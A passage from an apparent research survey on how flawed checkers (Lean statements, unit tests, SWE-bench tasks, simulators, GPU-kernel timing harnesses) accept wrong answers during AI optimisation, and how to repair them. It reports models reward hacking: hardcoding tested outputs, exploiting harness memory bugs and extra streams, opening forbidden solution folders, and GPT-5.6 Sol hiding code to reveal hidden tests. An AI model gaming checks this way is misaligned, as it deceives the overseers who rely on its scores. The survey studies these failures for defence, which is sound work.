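Lean's error messages accounted for most of the increase in the share of the agent's translations that compiled. But nearly half of the additional translations that compiled because of this feedback failed the fidelity test. The agent revised its statements until Lean accepted them, and some revisions changed the meaning. This is a small case of corruption caused by repeated repair alone, without any training.

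Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes. Judging alone, GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote in a single attempt, but only 21% of its own single attempts. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled, but a closer review classified only four of them as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it helped judge its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had first validated the review method against human judgements.

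If that review is right, training either newer model on GPT-5.2's verdicts would be counterproductive. GPT-5.2 would mostly penalise faithful translations, and the model being trained could learn to write whatever GPT-5.2 most easily recognises. To avoid this, the judge would need to improve along with the translator.

Research papers are harder to formalise than textbooks. When experts reviewed model-assisted formalisations for *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science, they revised 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. This difference is expected because the kernel catches mistakes in a proof but not in the statement being proved.

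Language models can help people find bad statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, many with known faults, and it found 91% of the errors. But only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so people would have to rule out about three false alarms for every real error.

Some developers put such a judge into the reward. *ReForm* (2025) describes a translator that earns a reward only if Lean accepts its statement and a language model finds it consistent with the original question. This prevents the crude failure of giving every problem the same statement, but it makes the reward depend on a learned judge again.

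A loop can avoid the fidelity problem by writing statements directly in Lean, so there is no original to match. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had language models read Mathlib files and propose useful missing lemmas. Another model filtered out apparent falsehoods, leaving 4,028 statements, and several provers together proved 37% of them. In a sample of the unproved statements, 78% were mathematically sound. The unsound ones waste effort, but a sound kernel will never accept a proof of a false statement. As evidence of the lemmas' quality, Liu and colleagues point to the small selection that Mathlib has accepted.

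### Software specifications

Verified software has the same weakness. A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input, but the specification may be wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes two such errors in libcrux, a cryptographic library. Both concerned ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

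One error was in a formula that expands compressed numbers by multiplying by 3329, dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding. To round to the nearest whole number, the formula should add half the divisor before dividing. The specification always added 1664, which is correct for the reverse operation, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1, the formula turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

The program used the right formula. An attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake in the specification, but Symbolic Software says the library's build settings let that part of the proof through unchecked. This claim comes from one side of a bitter dispute. CE Labs, which develops libcrux, had blocked Symbolic Software's account after the firm reported earlier bugs.

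Comparing code with a specification can reveal errors in either, unless both contain the same mistake. When a loop writes its own specifications, training can push it toward ones that are easy to satisfy. The weakest is "ensures true", which every program meets. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that such a specification can score higher during training than a serious attempt that fails verification, so its method gives trivial specifications a reward of zero.

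That penalty would not catch a specification that is too weak. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in ascending order but not require it to contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would satisfy this specification for every input, and a valid proof could confirm that. *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward more complete specifications, so the reward's quality depends partly on which cases those tests cover.

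## Unit tests and other finite checks that accept wrong answers

Most software has no formal specification, so training loops for models that write programs usually use tests to check the output. A test suite checks the intended behavior on some inputs without stating the general rule. A sorting program should work on every list, but a suite of 100 tests checks only 100 lists, and a program that passes may do anything on the others.

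### What a pass is worth

A program that gives the wrong output on 5% of inputs passes one randomly chosen test 95% of the time, but it passes 100 independently chosen tests only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how rare correct programs are. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, and only one is correct, while the other 999 are each wrong on 5% of inputs. If each wrong program has a 0.0059 chance of passing, about six of them pass (999 × 0.0059 ≈ 5.9), along with the correct one, so about 86% of the accepted programs are wrong.

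The same calculation gives these shares of wrong programs among the accepted ones:

| Correct attempts | 100 tests | 200 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 97% | 17% |

A loop that goes on to harder problems with test suites of the same size moves down a column of the table, because a smaller share of its attempts are correct. A fairly small number of extra tests can make up for this, since about 45 offset a tenfold drop in that share.

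Rarer errors are harder to catch. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 passes 100 random tests 90% of the time. Catching it as reliably as 100 tests catch a program that is wrong on one input in 20 would take about 5,100 tests. But engineers choose tests where bugs are common, such as an empty list or a list with repeated numbers, so 100 well-chosen tests can catch far more bugs than 100 random ones.

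The calculation fails for a program that a person or training process has fitted to the tests. A program that stores the 100 tested inputs with their expected outputs passes every time, and enlarging the fixed set only means it must store more.

### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that open-source projects have already fixed. The model sees the code and the problem report, and its fix has to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the original code and checks that the fix solves the problem, while the other passes on the original code and checks that the fix breaks nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI paid engineers to filter out unfair tasks, leaving 500 in a set called SWE-bench Verified.

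OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, nearly all of which cause the tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests require one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it doesn't include a function by that name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

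OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% estimated by the research group Epoch AI. The choice of tasks also made the audit better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax, because a wrong fix that passes leaves no failure to investigate.

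Strict tests can also distort a score. When tests require a function name that the problem report doesn't give, a model that saw the project's real fix during training can reproduce that name, while a model working only from the report has to guess. A loop that trained on such tasks would partly reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning recalled an option from the project's release notes that the tests required but the task description did not.

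OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

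Most of the faults again cause good work to be rejected: overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements, and misleading prompts. Only low test coverage lets bad work through, because an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, and the two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other. Low coverage is the most important fault for a training loop and seems to be the hardest to detect.

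By the audit's agent-assisted count, about 23% of the tasks had faults of the kind that reject correct solutions. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%, which is below the reported 80.3%. Some models must have passed a few of them, by lucky guesses or other means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

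### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Software projects also hold patches to a higher standard than passing the tests. Reed's figure, that maintainers would reject almost half of the patches that automatic graders accept, matches a study by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

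Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this, the agents' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score on average.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. If the goal is code that a project can maintain, the second group also counts as errors that the tests accepted, but no test in the suite was meant to check for maintainability. The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, which human contributors rarely face, and METR does not claim that the agents could not do better.

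The study provides little evidence on whether optimisation widens the gap. Merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant and shrank when METR counted only the leading models. Merge rates would also rise more slowly than test scores if maintainers accepted a constant share of passing patches, whereas Reed's argument requires that share to fall. There is some evidence of a fall between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the newer model passed many more tests but more of its passing patches failed to work. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

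### Wrong fixes that earned a reward

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by trying to write patches that pass the tests but behave wrongly. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and called a task hackable if any outputs differed.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable, compared with 57.8% for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the figure depends as much on the attacker as on the tests. Both attackers could see the start of the reference fix, which a model in training could not. Without it, the figure for Sonnet 5.5 was 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong, and when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the problem report describes, the figure fell to 10.2%.

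One result supports the case for tests. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 31% of its "exploits" that passed the tests matched that fix. For small bugs, the shortest way to pass the tests is often to fix the bug, although the model may also have remembered some of these fixes.

Attacks show that tests can accept wrong answers, but not what models do when nobody asks them to cheat. Rajan looked for evidence of that in SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 records of an agent's coding work. Its developers kept only records whose patches passed the tests, then fine-tuned another model on them. Of 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer from the reference on a case the problem report described. An AI reviewer judged most of those differences harmless and put the share of wrong fixes at 6.9%. Similar checks gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym, another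 training set, and 2.3% for a newer one from Nvidia.

One wrong fix contained a special case for the exact path the test checked. Another removed the security checks from a login service. No human labelled these cases, so the percentages depend on AI reviewers, but anyone can reproduce the differences in output by running the code.

Estimates of how often tests accept wrong fixes vary widely with the definition of "wrong". On a benchmark called DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 12 wrong fixes among 1,344 passing patches, or 0.9%. TestJack, a rival method that writes extra tests for each passing patch, rejected 43.5% of the passing runs it examined on the same benchmark. Rajan's figure is a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it showed a visible difference on a stated requirement and several AI reviewers agreed. TestJack keeps an extra test only if the reference solution passes it,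 but such a test could still require a detail that the instructions leave open, so some of the rejected patches may be correct. The true rate probably lies between the two.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

A finite check can accept wrong answers even in a small logic puzzle. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, labeled each train eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applied the answer to the listed trains and compared the results with the labels. It therefore also accepted "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound", which repeats the given labels instead of stating a general rule.

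To expose such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties, then tested the same answer again. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of labels fails because labels such as "train 0" are no longer in use.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the original check but failed after renaming. GPT-5 Mini gave more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest, and the small GPT-5 Nano gave 368. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1".

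Helff and colleagues found no such answers from models trained without RLVR, and they blame RLVR for them. However, they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The Olmo models are better evidence because their training is public. Olmo 3 32B, which was trained with RLVR, gave no such answers, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, gave 13 in 1,000. So RLVR does not always teach models to give such answers, and the increase at most suggests that longer RLVR can.

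*SpecBench* (2026) applies a related idea to large programs, such as databases, that agents write from scratch. The agent can see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. The benchmark's "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, so a program that passes 95% of the first and 60% of the second has a gap of 35 points. The name may be too harsh, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time, and an unfinished program would have a gap even if the agent hadn't tried to game the tests.

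### When cheating makes a score unreadable

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

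The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model for work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three resulting estimates robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A self-improvement loop that used this suite as its measure would have lacked such outside evidence unless people supplied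 it.

Models also differ in how often they look at answers left within reach. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave models 89 command-line tasks, with the solutions and tests in a folder they could open. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of runs. A general warning against unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it.

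Reading a file that nobody has forbidden is not clearly cheating. In one run that included no warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. But in a training loop, the reward would have been the same whether or not the model admitted it.

The models opened the files more often on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in most of the models and games it tested, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Harder problems can therefore raise the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones, because correct attempts become rarer and shortcuts more common.

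### How much better tests help

Defenders of tests can point out that engineers know how to repair most of these faults, and several repairs have a measured effect.

Hidden tests are the most familiar remedy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends fuzzing a checker before training, that is, automatically generating many wrong answers and seeing which ones pass. Ray built a deliberately weak checker for short Python functions, which ran only visible tests and also accepted programs that just printed the expected text. It accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Once it required the function to return the right value, it accepted 26, and once it also ran hidden tests, it accepted none. Because Ray designed both the faults and the repairs, the last result shows only that hidden tests catch these particular faults.

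Fuzzing can also find faults in software in real use. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong under Ray's rules. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but was not properly marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, and both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers.

AI models can write many extra tests. According to Rajan, TestJack's tests rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs across five benchmarks. But generated tests are often wrong. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the model-written repair tests failed on the reference fix. An AI judge then rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but only one was when Rajan ran the tests.

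The remedy was to run each test on both the reference fix and the wrong fix, and keep it only if the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed. This produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. The method needs a reference solution, so it can be used on benchmarks, where a person has already solved each problem, but not in a loop that works on problems nobody has solved.

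Extensive manual repairs also leave gaps in tests. Engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-bench Pro and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from this version, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of them. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

Property-based testing catches tables like that and does not need a reference solution. The tester states a property that every output must have, and a program checks it on random inputs. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 fails almost at once. The inputs must be new each time, because a program can otherwise store the answers. One of the wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data detected the fixed random seeds in the tests and looked up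 the answers.

The renaming check for train puzzles is a test of this kind, since it relies on the property that a rule should not depend on names. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with the renaming checker. With the original, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is a large effect, though from one run of each kind on one type of puzzle. (Leaky tests do not always matter so much: *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered comparison on short Python problems, found a held-out difference of 0.20 points, according to Rajan.)

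An answer could also get past the renaming check by describing each train instead of naming it, as in "it has a red car with three wheels, or a blue car with a flat roof". Testing answers on trains the model has never seen would catch most such cases.

Graders for scientific tasks seem more reliable than tests of code. Rajan gave an AI agent an hour on each of 61 such tasks to get past the grader by any means except reading the tests or tampering with the grading, and it never succeeded. But 5 of 40 graders accepted at least one correct output that Rajan had deliberately spoiled by rescaling numbers or deleting values, so the agent's failure doesn't show that the graders reject every wrong answer.

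The last defence is isolation, or running the grader where the agent cannot read or change it. Rajan cites a project in which one AI attacked the graders of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and another repaired them, all inside an isolated sandbox. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. Because the project combined isolation with repeated repairs, it is unknown how much of the improvement came from each.

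Keeping a grader isolated takes continual work. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large reinforcement-learning run, lists leaks in several public training environments. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left the real fix in the project's version history, where an agent could look it up. The team audited its environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

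## Simulators and measured performance

Many self-improving loops score an attempt with a number, such as the result of a game, the distance a simulated robot walked or the time a program took to run. How that number can differ from the goal depends on what produced it:

- In a board game, the simulator is the task. A program that applies the rules of Go is not an approximation of some other, more real Go.
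- In physics and engineering, the simulator is a model of something else, and a design may score well only because the model is wrong.
- For the speed of a program or the length of wire in a chip layout, the score is a measurement. A harness supplies the inputs, takes the reading and checks the output, and any of these steps can have faults.

### Go and the limits of self-play

Go is the purest case because the rules determine the winner, so the win signal has no errors for training to exploit. The Go program KataGo still has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. The program draws KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. This worked even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of look-ahead per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat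 several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The weakness comes from gaps in KataGo's self-play training. KataGo can search only so far ahead, and its network judges the positions where the search stops. The network learned to do this mostly from games between copies of KataGo, which had little reason to aim for such rings. Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in a million, and KataGo misjudges it every time. Fixing the mistake would change the result of about one game in a million, so training provides almost no signal for correcting it. But an opponent who steers towards rings can make the same mistake decide most games.

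Whether this counts as Goodhart degradation depends on the goal. KataGo's training results were a fair guide if the goal is a program that beats ordinary opponents, but only a proxy if the goal is a program that nobody can beat, because they came from a narrow range of opponents and that goal depends on the most dangerous one. Even for the second goal, the ring attacks show a weakness that training had never removed. It would be corruption only if KataGo had become worse against these attacks as its training score rose.

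KataGo's developers trained it on the missing positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, with KataGo using 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move. The main developer then added positions from that attack, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps. These rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the extra training helped. However, the new attacks mainly changed the shape of the stones inside the ring, which hardly affects correct play and does not confuse people, so KataGo may have learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general principle.

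A win signal must also come from the rules alone to be exact. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a 1997 student competition for programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry won many games by playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

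### Errors in simulated physics

That entry came from digital evolution, in which a program randomly varies a set of designs, keeps the high scorers and repeats the process. Researchers have used the method with simulated physics since the 1990s, and the searches have often found errors in the simulators.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks to swim. Some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The energy of a weight bouncing on a spring, for example, should stay constant, but the Euler method multiplies it by 1 + ω²h² at every step, where h is the step length in seconds and ω is the oscillation rate in radians per second. With h = 0.01, the energy grows over ten seconds by about 10% if ω = 1 and about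 21,000-fold if ω = 10. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but fast twitching gave them free energy in a similar way.

In a later project on soft robots, the simulator based its time step on the number of cells in a robot. The search favoured robots with very few cells, which made the steps long enough for a robot to sink into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed the robot back out, and the push moved it along. The robot's design changed the accuracy of the measure, which is a case of causal Goodhart.

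Another search, in 1997, looked for ways to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. It found that an enormous braking force produced a number too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Researchers could usually patch such errors, and Sims's creatures later found ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. But patching did not always work. One group searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model that physicists had carefully checked. The search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled that out, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

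Lehman and colleagues collected these stories because they were surprising, so they are not evidence of how often searches exploit a simulator. Random variation and selection were enough to produce the exploits, which shows that exploitation requires no intelligence or intent.

### Timing GPU kernels

Neural networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic there, are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Faster GPU kernels save money, and a computer can time them automatically, so writing them looks like an ideal task for a self-improving loop.

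In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. Sakana claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as their equivalents in PyTorch, a standard library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user had examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. Sakana then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to an update to the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

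*Kevin* (2025) explains a bug of this kind in KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used. The harness ran a reference program first, then the GPU kernel under test. The kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would therefore pass, and would run faster because it did less work. The fix was to run the kernel before the reference program. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing at all among the common hacks.

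In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published a stricter harness that tests several kinds of input and measures time in more than one way. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the faulty tasks. Some cheating GPU kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In some of the faulty tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. For example, if every correct output is below 0.001 and a harness tolerates errors of 0.01, a program that always returns zero will pass.

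Other groups found faults in the timing. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced code that created extra streams, which distorted the harness's time measurements. The harness measured an 18-fold speed-up, but the computation was no faster. Unlike most known exploits in Lean, this one arose during ordinary training.

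In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia ran an AI agent on 235 GPU-kernel problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking. The benchmark's harness keeps the GPU's clock speed fixed. It also clears the GPU's fast memory between runs, because even a legitimate program can look faster on a second run if its data is already in that memory.

Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could run a GPU kernel. This is the larger of two times: the kernel's arithmetic operations divided by the chip's peak rate, and the data it must move divided by the memory's peak rate. A kernel that must move 8 gigabytes through memory that delivers at most 8,000 gigabytes a second needs at least one millisecond. If it is timed at 0.1 milliseconds, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped some work. Comparing a kernel's time with this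 limit would not reveal that it skipped a tenth of the work if it still took two milliseconds.

Some disputes are about what the score should count. *CANN Bench* (2026) tests similar programs for Huawei's Ascend chips, which are neural processing units (NPUs) rather than GPUs. It gives credit for speed only if the harness can validate the output and attribute the running time to the submitted NPU kernel. A submission that only calls an existing library routine therefore earns nothing. This rule suits a test of whether a model can write such kernels, but someone who only wants a fast answer might be happy with the library call.

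A GPU kernel that is correct and accurately timed at one input size may still fail at another. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes that developers state the full range of sizes a kernel must handle and draw test cases from all of it. This would catch a kernel that works only at the benchmark's sizes, though the paper does not claim to eliminate reward hacking.

The problem extends beyond specialised chips. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models also exploited the test setup on GSO, a benchmark that tests how well they speed up ordinary software.

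### AlphaEvolve outside its own evaluator

The best evidence that such loops can produce real gains comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. In this system, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each version, and high-scoring versions become the starting points for the next round.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a rule the system found for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres had been in production for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*, the search had scored the rule in a simulator built from past workloads. The rule could therefore have fitted the quirks of those workloads, but live use tested it on new ones.

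AlphaEvolve also sped up a key kernel for Google's own AI chips by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The evaluator timed the kernel on real chips with realistic input sizes. The two figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time. A large gain in the measure, kernel speed, can therefore produce only a small gain in the goal, shorter training, even when nothing is wrong with either.

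AlphaEvolve improved routing efficiency in FM Logistic's warehouses by 10.4%. Google Cloud says the team had added penalties for unworkable plans, such as ones that overloaded forklifts or missed orders. Without these penalties, a plan could have scored well for short routes that no warehouse could use.

All these figures come from Google, which sells access to AlphaEvolve, and they cover only successes, so readers cannot tell how many high-scoring programs failed later. Outsiders can check the mathematical results more easily. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried the system on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, a problem might require a function that is positive everywhere, while the evaluator checks only certain points. The function (x − 0.5)² − 0.1 would pass a check that used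 only whole numbers, where it is always positive, even though it is negative at 0.5.

A proof can rule out errors that a finite set of tests would miss. One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find the smallest possible Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side, it found a set with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for any prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator had tried only a finite list of primes, so a high score did not prove the formula for every such prime. Another Google system, Deep Think, supplied proofs for constructions of this kind, and AlphaProof formalised one of them in Lean. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. The new sets were only slightly smaller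 than those already known.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) likewise kept the search separate from the final check in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*. They used AlphaEvolve to make their checking program up to 10,000 times faster, which let them search for larger structures. Because the fast version might contain mistakes, their theorems rely on a slow brute-force check, which for one structure covered on the order of 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) conditions. An error in the fast checker could therefore waste search time without making a false theorem look true.

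### Whether reality can be gamed

A loop's reward is a reading from an instrument, and people have to decide what the instrument measures and under what conditions. Reddy M and Karmakar write that reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted", which is true in the narrow sense that none of the false speed-ups made a chip work faster than physics allows.

The extra-stream exploit worked because the instrument was faulty. An accurate instrument can also mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. When researchers limited processor time for an automatic program-repair system, it produced programs that slept forever. These programs used almost no processor time, as measured, but they never finished. Similarly, a harness can compute a chip layout's wire length exactly, but a layout with short wires may still run too hot.

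Even an accurate measurement of the right quantity may not hold outside the conditions tested. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could distinguish two electrical signals. Every candidate ran on a real chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. The tests had covered only one chip in one room, much as a test suite covers only some inputs.

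Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by making the simulator more precise, but this takes more computing time. Halving the Euler method's time step doubles the computation and, for the fast spring, reduces the false energy gain from about 21,000-fold to about 150-fold. A more accurate numerical method would remove most of the remaining error. Neither change helps with effects the model leaves out, such as wear or dust.

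Real trials can reveal effects that a simulator omits, but they are slower and sometimes destructive, so it makes sense to use them selectively. One team evolved thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk in simulation, then had the damaged robot try a few of them in the real world. In under two minutes, it found a gait that worked. The simulator only had to produce promising gaits, because the robot chose between them based on the real trials.

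In toy experiments with short programs, Reddy M and Karmakar found that testing the attempts the learned measure currently favoured required about a tenth as many real tests as choosing attempts at random. Each real test meant running a short program, which takes almost no time. Testing a chip design can require months of manufacturing, so a loop may have to run for many rounds on simulated scores before anyone learns whether those scores were right.

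## Whether small checker errors grow under optimisation

Outside formal proof, almost every checker accepts some wrong answers. Over a long training run, these errors could become rarer, stay at a steady share of answers, or displace the correct ones. Moya and colleagues worked out which happens when RLVR optimises against a fixed, flawed checker.

### When the share of errors grows

Two numbers describe the state of training. The acceptance rate p is the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and the error share q is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. An answer is therefore accepted and correct with probability p_G = p(1 − q), and accepted but wrong with probability p_H = pq.

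Accuracy can rise even as the error share, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, grows. If acceptance rises from 20% to 60% while the error share doubles from 10% to 20%, accuracy rises from 18% to 48%. Accuracy falls only when the growing error share removes more correct answers than the rising acceptance rate adds. This happens when p·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dp/dt, where p is the acceptance rate and q is the error share.

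To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction g that raises acceptance fastest. Each kind of answer also has a direction of its own. The gradient of the log-probability of correct answers, s_G, points towards parameters that make correct answers more likely. The gradients s_H and s_N do the same for accepted errors and rejected answers. The derivation takes three steps:

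1. The log-odds of error, z = log(p_H / p_G), rise exactly when q rises. They change at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g, a dot product that is positive when the two directions broadly agree.
2. Since p is the sum of p_G and p_H, g equals p[(1 − q)s_G + q·s_H]. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, g also equals −(1 − p)s_N.
3. Multiplying the first expression for g by 1 − p, the second by p, and adding them gives g = p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q·s_H − s_N].

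Putting this g into the rate from step 1 gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

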